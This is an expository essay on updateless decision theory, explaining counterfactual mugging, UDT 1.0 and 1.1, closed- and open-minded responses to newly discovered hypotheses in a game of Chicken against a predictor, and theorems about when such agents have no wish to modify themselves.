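# Updateless decision theory for agents that may discover new hypotheses

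## What updateless decision theory says and what it assumes about the agent's hypotheses

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose what to do. Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In most theories of rational choice, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. It calculates this by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Ordinarily, an agent uses its latest ones, which reflect everything it has seen so far. An updateless agent uses the probabilities it held before it had seen anything, chooses the overall plan with the highest expected utility under them, and carries out that plan.

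The agent's decisions then depend heavily on its starting probabilities. Any real agent, human or machine, starts with a limited set of hypotheses about the world and will eventually think of one outside that set. Dai's theory has no rule for what to do then, and people who otherwise find the theory attractive disagree about what the rule should be.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes any observation into account. The agent updates when, after an observation, it replaces those probabilities with new ones that treat the observation as certain. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as taking an umbrella if the sky is dark and leaving it at home if the sky is clear. An updateful agent looks at the sky, updates, and then picks the best action, whereas an updateless agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior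 and then takes the action that policy assigns to the sky it sees.

An updateless agent and an updating agent mostly do the same thing. In an example from Dai's post, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a higher score the more accurate its statements are. The policy with the best average score, judged before the first draw, is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what an updating agent would say. An updateless agent's policy can therefore still depend on what it observes. For the two agents to agree, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), what the agent does after one observation must have almost no effect on what happens after the other possible observations, or on how likely each observation was. When this condition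 fails, it is usually because the agent is dealing with a predictor, another agent that foresees its policy and chooses its own action in response.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a few months before Dai's post. Demski and colleagues use the following version, with smaller sums. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

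An updateful agent first updates on the coin having landed heads. The probability of tails falls to zero, so the $100 no longer contributes to the expected value. The agent then has to choose between losing $10 and losing nothing, and it refuses to pay. An updateless agent keeps the probability of tails at one half and compares policies.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
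| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. So the agent hands over the $10, even though it sees that the coin landed heads and knows it will get no reward. Nesov's original version had stakes of $100 and $10,000, with heads and tails swapped, which gives the policy an expected value of $4,950.

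In Nesov's version of the game, the agent cannot have signed a contract to pay, because it hears of the game only after the coin has landed. It also has no reputation to protect, because it will never meet Omega again. Any reason to pay must therefore come from the way it makes decisions. The case for paying is that even an agent that refuses in the moment would, if asked before the toss, have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays. An agent that decides as its earlier self would have wished gets the benefit of every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance. The case against paying is that the agent loses $10 and gets nothing back. Nesov left open whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, and the question remains unresolved.

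The argument for updatelessness looks stronger where the updateless agent ends up visibly richer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) works through a puzzle called Transparent Newcomb. The agent sees two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other holding either $1 million or nothing. It may take both or only the second. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand. An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because by then the extra thousand is free. But the predictor usually foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the second box empty, and they average about $11,000. Agents that would leave the thousand average $990,010. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about functional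 decision theory, a close relative of UDT, objects that the agent can see that the million is there and yet is supposed to treat this as irrelevant.

An updateless agent pays Omega only if a policy of paying makes money on average. If h is the probability of heads, that policy earns an average of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive only when h is below 10/11. Demski and colleagues use this threshold in a variant where the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega, on tails, considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same flips, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them, much as an updateful gambler would, and pay only if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the flips show. How much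 the agent should rely on evidence therefore depends on how much the predictor uses the same evidence in its prediction.

### Two versions of the theory

Write p for the prior, u for utility, o for the agent's observation, a for an action and π for a policy, so that π(o) is the action the policy pairs with o. E_p(u | X) is the expected utility, by the prior, on the supposition that X is true. An updateful agent of the simplest kind then chooses

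the action a that maximises E_p(u | a and o),

while Dai's first version, which people now call UDT 1.0, has the agent choose

the action a that maximises E_p(u | π(o) = a).

In the first formula, the agent supposes that o has happened, which removes every world where o does not happen from the sum. In the second, it supposes only that it is an agent that answers o with a. This also has consequences in the tails world, where Omega is working out how the agent would have answered.

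UDT 1.0 handles one observation at a time, and in February 2010 Dai pointed out that this can go wrong. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must press either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. The agent remembers these payoffs throughout.

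The agent should press green both times. But an agent following UDT 1.0 chooses only its current press and treats the other press as uncertain. If it gives probability q to the other press being red, then pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it prefers red whenever q is above 2/3. An agent whose prior puts q above 2/3 will press red in the first round, reason the same way in the second, and leave with $5, having correctly expected itself to press red. This happens only because the experimenter tells the agent which round it is in. If the two rounds looked identical, a single choice would determine both presses and the agent would pick green.

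Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose everything at once:

the policy π that maximises E_p(u | π).

The buttons allow four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent chooses the $10 policy regardless of what it expects itself to do. McAllister (2011) sets out the procedure formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement. It keeps the best one and, as long as it remembers that mapping, never needs to calculate an expected utility again. Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent this way, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking in new situations.

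Neither formula settles the separate question of what an agent should take its policy to influence. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) treats updatelessness as a way of planning and UDT as one theory that plans this way. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction by classifying agents on two axes. The first is whether the agent is updateful or updateless, and the second is what it takes its choice to influence. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about everything correlated with it, a causal agent considers only the choice's physical effects, and a functional agent imagines fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or simulates that procedure. In Transparent Newcomb, all three kinds of agent take both boxes if they are updateful and leave the thousand if they are updateless. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy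 of oneself (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do), causal agents betray and the other two kinds cooperate, whether or not they are updateless. Missing hypotheses are a problem for updateless agents of all three kinds.

### Possibilities missing from the prior

Every updateless formula above uses the same prior p throughout the agent's life. The theory's best-known virtue depends on this. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent following UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. The proof is that for any policy involving self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by assumption scores just as well. Both scores are calculated from the same fixed prior, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that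 comes to think its prior was missing something.

In Dai's design, the agent comes with a list of programs, each representing a way the whole world might run, and with preferences over how they run. McAllister's formal version also requires, for each program, a set of histories it might produce, "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". The agent chooses the policy that is best for the worlds on that list. A world missing from the list has no weight in the choice, however likely it would have seemed to someone who had thought of it.

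Dai suggested that the list of hypotheses could include every structure that exists mathematically. An agent with a prior over all of mathematics would never come across a new hypothesis. But the same post names the unsolved problems with this approach, including how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts one has not worked out (logical uncertainty). In practice, an agent with finite time and memory will work from a much shorter list, and this is the kind of agent Macé and colleagues have in mind.

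They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from being unaware of it, and mention a board-game player who discovers a crucial rule midgame. In chess, for example, the en passant rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, as though it had advanced only one. A player who knows the rule but doubts that her opponent will use it is uncertain. She gives the capture a probability of, say, 5%, and plans a response to it. A player who never learned the rule is unaware of the capture. He hasn't assigned it any probability, even a low one, and he discovers that his plans assumed the wrong rules when he loses a pawn to it.

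It is tempting to say that he should now simply update. In the strict sense of the word he cannot. The standard rule for updating, conditioning, gives any proposition X, after one learns evidence E, the new probability

p(X and E) / p(E).

Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, illustrates conditioning with a friend called Jan, who may be liberal (probability 3/12), centrist (2/12) or conservative (7/12). Someone who learns that Jan is not a conservative drops the 7/12 and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 5/12, which gives 3/5 and 2/5. Now suppose that this person instead learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist and wonders whether Jan might be one. "Jan is a leftist" had no prior probability, so the fraction has no numerator. Setting the numerator to zero doesn't help, because the result is still zero. After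 conditioning on any evidence that could be stated in the old terms, the probabilities of the old possibilities still add up to 1, which leaves none for a fourth.

Pettigrew calls this kind of awareness growth expansion. In the other kind, refinement, an agent learns to divide an old possibility into parts. Suppose someone sorts people only into left and right, and gives probability 4/5 to Jan's being on the left. If they then learn to tell libertarians from authoritarians on each side, their old probability does not determine how to divide the 4/5 between the two. Reserving some probability in advance for "something I have not thought of" is not enough either. An agent can hardly plan for a world when it knows only that it forgot that world, and the size of the reserve does not determine how much of it a new hypothesis should get. Some other rule has to supply the new probabilities, and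 philosophers disagree about which one.

An updateful agent also has this problem, but however it arrives at new probabilities, it can then act on them. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its original prior, so it must also decide whether the discovery should affect its plan at all.

A case from the discussion under Nesov's post applies this to the decision whether to pay the $10. It adds a second being, No-mega, who is as reliable as Omega but never asks for anything. No-mega gives $100 (matching the stakes above) to any agent that would have refused Omega, and nothing to an agent that would have paid. Let n be the probability that the agent meets No-mega instead of Omega. Paying then yields an average of 45(1 − n) dollars and refusing yields 100n, so paying is better only if n is below 9/29, or about 31%.

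Suppose an agent's prior contains Omega but nothing else of the kind, so its policy is to pay. Omega appears and the coin lands heads. Only then does the agent think of No-mega, and it judges that it would have considered the two equally likely at the start. Under its original prior, paying is worth $45 and refusing is worth $0. Under the prior it now thinks it should have had, paying is worth $22.50 and refusing is worth $50. Excluding No-mega from the calculation because Omega is the one that appeared would be updating, and an agent that allowed itself to do that would also have to exclude tails.

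In this example the old policy at least has an entry for the situation, but sometimes a policy has none. *UDT1.01*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor Diffractor (2024), calls observations "unplanned" if an agent could not, or did not, write down a response to them ahead of time.

An agent that discovers a new hypothesis could respond in several ways. It can ignore the discovery and keep to its original plan, which Macé and colleagues call closed-minded updatelessness. It can also rebuild its prior as though it had known of the hypothesis from the beginning, then follow the policy that is best by the rebuilt prior. They call this open-minded updatelessness and prefer it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) also supports this approach. A related proposal is that the agent should learn from experience which prior it ought to have been using. Another approach treats the hypotheses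 as parties with different interests and the choice of policy as a bargain among them. Finally, the agent can give up updatelessness as a general rule, update on everything, and make commitments only where they are beneficial. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly supports this last view, since it attributes the appeal of such choices to something outside decision theory, "cooperating with your past self".

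## Keeping the original plan after a new hypothesis appears

The simplest response to a new hypothesis is to keep the original plan, which is called closed-minded updatelessness. A closed-minded agent may fully understand the new hypothesis, but it acts as if it had never thought of it. Macé and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable when the prior leaves out something important. The case for closed-mindedness is stronger than their judgment suggests, because it rests largely on the reasons for being updateless at all.

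### Chicken against a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must either dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither swerves. In the version that Macé and colleagues use, one driver, Alice, faces a predictor. The predictor moves first, knowing exactly how Alice would respond to either move, and picks the move that is best for itself given her policy. Alice sees that move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

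Suppose Alice waits to see what the predictor does and then takes the better option. If it dares, she will swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. Now suppose her policy is to dare whatever happens. If the predictor dares, they will crash, so it swerves and she gets 0. Responding to a dare by daring would lose her 10, but she never has to do it as long as the predictor foresees that response and wants to avoid a crash.

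Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor that might exist, which they call crazy and which dares whatever Alice's policy is. A predictor counts as crazy if it dares by mistake, wrongly expects Alice to swerve, or prefers crashing, so it need not be irrational. Assume for now that Alice has known about both types from the start and that her prior gives probability c to the crazy one. Only two of her policies matter, because she never gains by swerving when the predictor has already swerved.

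| Alice's policy | Against the normal predictor | Against the crazy predictor | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | It swerves: 0 | It dares: −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | It dares: −1 | It dares: −1 | −1 |

Always daring is worth (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−10) = −10c. Swerving at a dare is worth −1 against either type, so it is the better policy when c is above 1/10. The threshold is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from crashing. If Alice lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, swerving would be better whenever c was above 1%.

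When c is 5%, always daring has an average payoff of −0.5, and an updateless Alice adopts that policy. One time in twenty, she sees the predictor dare. She can infer that it is the crazy type, because the normal type would have swerved, but she still dares and loses 10 instead of 1. This is like handing Omega the $10 after the coin has landed heads. Alice accepts a loss in the world she is in because her policy gains in other worlds, and she took that loss into account when she chose the policy.

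### The case for never revising the plan

If an agent never revises its plan, nobody can profit by giving it new ideas. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains the general point using the game of Chicken. A player who watches her rival and backs down whenever the rival is aggressive makes her move depend on the rival's, which gives the rival power over what she does. Even just thinking about what the rival will probably do can have the same effect, if the rival can predict what she will conclude.

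New hypotheses create the same weakness. If Alice would swerve once she suspected that the predictor might be crazy, then a normal predictor has a reason to make her suspect it. The predictor has no such reason if nothing she thinks of later can change her response.

Dagon, a LessWrong commenter on the post by Macé and colleagues, argues that in ordinary Chicken any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is more than 1,000 to 1 confident that she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. Being able to back out then hurts her if the opponent commits in the meantime, because she will swerve. She would have done better with a commitment that the opponent knew to be firm. Dagon adds that a player can later regret a commitment without having been wrong to make it. Macé and colleagues also list some circumstances in which an open-minded agent might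 want to become closed-minded. A fixed policy may take fewer resources to run, and it may be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

The other argument for closed-mindedness is that it prevents conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves. If an agent changes its plan as it learns, its earlier self may have a reason to prevent the change. Demski has an imaginary interlocutor make this argument, saying that an agent that updates has an incentive to become one that doesn't. The interlocutor also says that an agent must trust its own prior, since the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can articulate.

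The interlocutor backs this up with a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. An agent that rates sets of beliefs by how well it expects to do by acting on them tends to rate its own highest. Demski answers that this holds only for alternative beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more relevant information, even though she doesn't know what his beliefs are. She can think the same about her own future beliefs. An agent that suspects that its prior leaves something out is in much the same position.

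Consistency over time is also easier to achieve than the argument suggests. Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote the post on open-mindedness, pointed out in a comment on Soto's post that philosophers already have a theory of this, called sophisticated choice. An agent following it predicts what it will later want to do and makes only plans that it will carry out. A sophisticated but updateful Alice knows that she will swerve when dared, so she plans to swerve, gets −1, and never goes back on a plan.

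Wei Dai replied that a sophisticated agent still seems to lack something, because before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging it would turn itself into an agent that pays, if it could. Similarly, if someone offered Alice a pill before the game that would make her always dare, and she were sure the predictor was normal, she should take it, because it would raise her payoff from −1 to 0. The argument from consistency supports closed-mindedness only for an agent that would turn down every such pill.

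### Proofs that an updateless agent has no wish to modify itself

A property tiles if agents that have it are not motivated to change it, so that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues study tiling because a safeguard built into an AI system is of little use if the system is motivated to remove it. Earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this particular obstacle. In August 2024, Demski still knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. *Understanding Trust* presented several in March 2025, as what it calls mathematical sketches.

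In the model, some of the agent's actions are self-modifications, each of which forces its policy to give certain responses to certain observations. Every self-modification has a harmless imitation that looks identical from outside, such as a robot pretending to rewire itself with a soldering iron. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) behaves the same way without actually self-modifying. It replaces each self-modification with its imitation and includes from the outset the responses the modification would have forced.

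The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to, which Demski and colleagues call a fairness assumption. A fair environment can penalize an agent for walking east, since the agent can choose to walk somewhere else, but not for running on one kind of chip instead of another. Demski and colleagues think that any tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, since otherwise the environment could penalize agents for staying as they are.

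By fairness, π and eff(π) always have the same value, so the agent can get any benefit of self-modification without modifying itself. For example, Alice gets 0 from the normal predictor whether she takes the pill or only pretends to take it and then dares anyway.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one computation and so leaves no separate later decision for the agent to trust or distrust. They want a theorem that respects the Vingean Principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013. The principle requires that an agent be able to trust a later version of itself without predicting exactly what that version will do. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses its response to each observation separately.

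For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each of that policy's actions, judged one at a time, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. The red and green buttons from the earlier example violate this assumption. Pressing green twice is the best policy, but an agent that is 90% sure its other press is red values pressing green at $1 and pressing red at $4.50. Such an agent would have a reason to change itself into one that follows UDT 1.1.

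Once the assumption excludes such traps, the theorem follows from fairness and coordination. Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. Coordination implies that each action in that effective version looks at least as good as what the agent actually does. None of those actions is a self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this result depends mostly on the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

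Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later on, but it doesn't know which action this will lead to. Suppose it could modify itself now so as to force some particular action later. The proof compares the values of several options:

value of modifying itself now

= value of pretending to modify itself now and taking the forced action later

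≤ value of the best pair of actions, one now and one later

≤ value of the best action now, supposing that the later action is whichever one a search for the best pair would select

= value of the best action now.

The first equality is a more detailed fairness assumption, restricted so that each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force a further self-modification. The next step follows from the definition of "best". The second inequality is an assumption, called Faith in Joint Argmax, that the agent expects to do at least as well by relying on its own search as by using the best pair it could name. The final equality requires the agent to be certain that it will follow its rule and that the rule, applied to the later decision alone, will select the same action as the search for the best pair.

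Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They hope to loosen these limits but expect some to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for doing this without contradiction would take too much computation to use.

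They consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong as well. The agent need not know what it will do later, but it must know (or overestimate) how good that action will be, like a chess player who knows the value of her next move before she knows the move. A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces this assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. One condition of the new result is that the agent must keep trying every combination of actions to guarantee the best overall outcome without assumptions about how its decisions interact. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski has meanwhile given decision theory a lower priority and moved on to modelling trust between reasoners that do update.

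The fairness assumptions are also open to dispute. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that if an evidential agent rewrites its own decision procedure, the new version will try to benefit agents the original was correlated with when it made the change. Finnveden also argues that the new version will not cooperate in the same way with agents that only the new version is correlated with.

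A commenter on Demski's essay argued against tiling with an example in which a human decides whether to program an AI to take some action, and a superintelligent descendant of that AI faces the same choice a thousand years later. The human's decision is probably correlated mostly with the decisions of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. The human might not want the superintelligence to act on correlations that the human never had.

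Demski replied that the theory would need the assumption that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. The commenter agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample, but said it was a big assumption that they would not generally make for practical purposes. The detailed fairness assumption in the third theorem has the same effect, since it makes forcing an action now worth exactly as much as taking it later.

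### When the prior left something out

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems don't show that ignoring a new hypothesis is better than acting on it, because they use a fixed prior. Suppose Alice's prior contains only the normal predictor. One version of her would ignore a later thought about crazy predictors, and another would act on it. The two versions differ only in a situation that her prior doesn't include, so the prior can't rank one above the other.

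The original prior may also not deserve so much trust. Demski and colleagues describe the prior of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible". They model such an agent with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The early probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has not yet had time to make them coherent. The plan that looks best by those probabilities is therefore close to arbitrary.

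This weakens another claim by the interlocutor in Demski's essay, that UDT departs from what would be best in the agent's actual situation only for a good reason. As Demski writes, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason,'" and UDT guarantees only a reason according to the prior.

Closed-mindedness is an incomplete rule. Macé and colleagues note that an agent may become aware of a rule that makes its planned action impossible. For instance, a chess player might plan to castle while her king is in check, then learn that the rules forbid it. Her plan now gives her no guidance. Macé and colleagues think this is arguably not very problematic, and suggest that the agent could be open-minded in just these cases, or follow the possible policy closest to the old one.

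Each patch has a drawback. With the first, the player would rethink her plan if she learned that a move was illegal, but not if she learned that it was legal and would lose the game. With the second, she needs a way to measure how close one move is to another. The legal move that looks most like castling may not make her king safer, which could have been her reason for castling.

The most serious problem arises when Alice meets a predictor she never imagined. If her prior contains only the normal predictor, always daring seems to have no downside. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought it would never do. Even if she now realizes that some predictors dare regardless, and that she is probably facing one, a closed-minded Alice still dares and crashes. She loses 10, the same as the Alice who gave the crazy type a 5% chance, but unlike that Alice, she never weighed the crash against what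 her policy gained from normal predictors.

Macé and colleagues admit that a crazy predictor may be quite unlikely in this game, but they think the problem is more plausible in bargaining. For example, an agent might commit to a tough bargaining policy and then meet a counterpart that has committed to a principle of fairness the agent had never conceived of. Soto similarly worries that updateless agents in general might "act very silly" because of wrong beliefs they held when they froze their priors.

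A defender of closed-mindedness can still use Dagon's point about regret. Given what Alice knew, she was not wrong to commit to daring. That justifies her choice of plan, but not necessarily carrying it out now, when she can still turn the wheel.

In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted. With Omega's coin, it is clear what the past self wanted, because it had considered both heads and tails. But Alice's past self had no view about crazy predictors. Closed-mindedness holds her to the old plan as if she had chosen it as a response to them, when she chose it without knowing about them.

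## Revising the prior when a new hypothesis appears

A closed-minded Alice crashes into the crazy predictor because she follows a plan she made before she had thought of such a predictor. Macé and colleagues propose that she should follow the plan she would have made if she had thought of it. An open-minded agent revises its prior when a new hypothesis occurs to it. It then sticks to the best policy under the revised prior as firmly as any other updateless agent would.

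The revised probabilities are called open-minded priors, after the "open-minded Bayesianism" of the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn. Each time its awareness grows, an agent with open-minded priors replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, covering everything it is now aware of. Time 0 is the moment from whose perspective the agent chooses to be updateless, which in Chicken is the start of the game. The agent therefore uses its present understanding to decide what the prior should have been, but leaves out its present evidence. Alice can use her new ideas about what predictors might be like, but not the fact that this particular predictor has just dared.

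Macé and colleagues do not say what makes a prior the one the agent should have had. They like the idea of an agent that has principles for assigning a prior to any set of hypotheses and reapplies them whenever it discovers a new one. For example, if Alice's principle were to treat all types of counterpart as equally likely, she would assign each type a probability of 1/2 as soon as she thought of the crazy one. They call this example unrealistic. A little more realistically, she might consider how evolution could have shaped a predictor's reasoning, and how often it would produce a predictor that prefers crashing to yielding. Choosing this probability is a hard problem, and the rest of the proposal takes it as given.

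Once the agent has its revised prior, it follows the policy that is ex-ante optimal, meaning best as judged from time 0. In the notation used earlier for UDT 1.1, with p′ for the revised prior, it chooses

the available policy π that maximises E_p′(u | π).

This differs from UDT 1.1 only in using p′ instead of p and in restricting the choice to available policies, which are those that agree with everything the agent has already done. For instance, an agent that thinks of No-mega while Omega is still waiting for the $10 can switch to a policy of refusing. If it thinks of No-mega after paying, every available policy includes that payment, and the revised prior can affect only its later actions.

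### Chicken with a type that Alice had not imagined

At the start of the game, Alice is aware only of the normal predictor, and she is certain that it will swerve if her policy is to dare whatever happens. Macé and colleagues assume that if she sees it dare anyway, she will think of the possibility that the predictor is crazy. They also assume that the predictor is fully aware from the beginning, so it knows that seeing a dare would make her think of this.

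In the usual version of the game, Alice has two situations to plan for, because the predictor either swerves or dares. Here she has three, because what she has thought of also matters. Macé and colleagues describe these situations using a method from *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012). Game theorists usually draw a game as a single tree of possible moves. Heifetz and colleagues use several trees, so that a player who has not thought of some possibility can have a smaller tree in mind than a player who has. Alice's large tree contains both types of predictor, and her small one contains only the normal type. Her position in the game determines both what she considers possible and which trees she is aware of. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2023) uses this feature to explain why some standard shortcuts for analysing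 games fail when players may be unaware of some possibilities.

Macé and colleagues call the three situations histories. They write a policy as three letters, one for each history, with d for dare and s for swerve.

| History | What Alice has seen | Types she is aware of | Policy ddd | Policy dds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | The predictor swerved | Normal | Dare | Dare |
| h2 | The predictor dared | Normal | Dare | Dare |
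| h3 | The predictor dared | Normal and crazy | Dare | Swerve |

Alice's early picture of the game includes h2, where she sees a dare and takes it to come from a normal predictor that has inexplicably made a mistake. She never actually reaches h2, because seeing a dare always makes her think of the crazy type. Her original plan covers h1 and h2 but not h3. Heifetz and colleagues point out more generally that a player does not necessarily "own" her full strategy at the beginning, since it may cover situations she is not yet aware of. A closed-minded Alice fills in h3 by copying her entry for h2, while an open-minded Alice works out what the entry should be.

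The normal predictor foresees all three of her responses, including the one for h3 that she could not have written down herself. If it foresees ddd, it swerves, so she gets 0 and never thinks of a crazy predictor. If it foresees dds, it dares, because it knows that the dare will make her think of a crazy predictor and that she will then swerve. The crazy predictor dares in either case.

Let p now be the probability that the predictor is crazy under the prior Alice forms at h3. The policy ddd is then worth −10p, and dds is worth −1.

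| Probability of the crazy type | Value of ddd | Value of dds | What Alice does at h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −5 | −1 | Swerves |
| 1/10 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 1/20 | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |

These values and the threshold of 1/10 are the same as for an Alice who had known about both types from the beginning. The rule is meant to make an agent that discovers a hypothesis late do what it would have done if it had started with the hypothesis and a sensible probability for it, except where its earlier actions have already made that impossible.

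The normal predictor's move depends on a prior that Alice may never form. If she would assign the crazy type a prior of 1/20 once it occurred to her, the normal predictor foresees that she would dare at h3 and swerves, so she never has to consider the crazy type. If she would assign it 1/2, the normal predictor dares and she loses 1. Her principles for setting priors therefore affect her payoff even in games where she never uses them.

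### Why this is not ordinary updating

Alice could not have reached her new prior by conditioning, which gives no probability to a type she had never considered. She also could not condition on the predictor's dare, because she had been certain that it would swerve if she always dared. The dare therefore had probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Macé and colleagues say explicitly that they mean "specifying a new prior" over what the agent is now aware of.

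The proposal remains updateless, as the case where p is 1/20 shows. After seeing the dare, Alice can be sure that she is facing the crazy predictor, but she still dares, as she would if she had given that type a probability of 5% from the start. Her policy leaves her 1 better off against a normal predictor, which has a probability of 95% under her revised prior, and 9 worse off against the crazy one. On average she gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which raises her expected payoff from −1 to −0.5.

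An updateful agent could revise its prior in the same way, but it would then condition the revised prior on the dare. It would swerve whatever its value of p, because the predictor has already dared and swerving now loses less against either type. So revising the prior and updating on evidence are separate steps, and an open-minded updateless agent takes only the first.

The dare gives Alice the idea of a crazy predictor, but it is also very strong evidence that she has met one, and in practice she may find it hard to take the idea without the evidence. If the evidence influences her judgement of what her prior should have been, she will set p close to 1 and always swerve, just as an updateful agent would. She could test for this by asking what probability she would have chosen if a friend had mentioned crazy predictors before the game. Her answer should be the same p. It is easy to stipulate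 that an idealised Alice passes this test, but people are bad at setting aside something they have just seen, and it isn't obvious that an AI system would be much better at it.

The rule also doesn't help an agent think of the right hypothesis. Macé and colleagues mention that Alice might react to the dare by supposing that the predictor really swerved and that her senses have deceived her. If this is the only new possibility she thinks of, she has no reason to swerve, because she loses nothing by daring when the predictor has swerved. She will revise her prior and dare, and she will crash if the predictor turns out to be crazy.

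An example from Heifetz and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. A decision maker must choose between option 0 and option 1, and the right choice depends on which of two conditions, 0 or 1, holds. An expert who knows the condition recommends "0" or "1". Both lose 1 if the choice doesn't fit the condition, and the expert loses a further 10 for giving a false recommendation. The decision maker is aware only of condition 0, and the expert recommends "1".

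If the decision maker had conceived of condition 1 but given it probability zero, she could reason that the expert would not pay 10 to mislead her, infer that condition 1 must hold, and choose option 1. Because she has never conceived of it, she can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and she stays with option 0. The surprise might make her think of something new, but Heifetz and colleagues see no reason why it should be condition 1. She might instead imagine a condition in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, and then she would still choose option 0.

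### When a rival profits from the agent's new awareness

If Alice would swerve at h3, the normal predictor gains by daring. Macé and colleagues say that the predictor exploits her open-mindedness, and they define this kind of exploitability as a property of rules for choosing policies. A rule is exploitable if, for some decision problem, prior and type of adversary, the adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness, and the policy the agent then considers best does worse against that adversary than the one it considered best before. The definition evaluates both policies using the agent's new understanding of the game.

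In Chicken, suppose p is above 1/10, so that open-minded Alice switches from ddd to dds. The normal predictor's best move is then to dare, which increases her awareness. Against the normal predictor, dds earns her −1, while ddd would have earned her 0. She loses 1 by being open-minded, so the rule counts as exploitable. If p is 1/20, she keeps daring and loses nothing to the normal predictor, but the rule is still exploitable because she would have lost by following it with a different prior.

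The comparison covers only her payoff against the adversary that exploits her. Switching to dds lowers that payoff by 1 but raises her payoff against the crazy predictor by 9. If p is 1/2, the switch raises her average payoff by 4, from −5 to −1.

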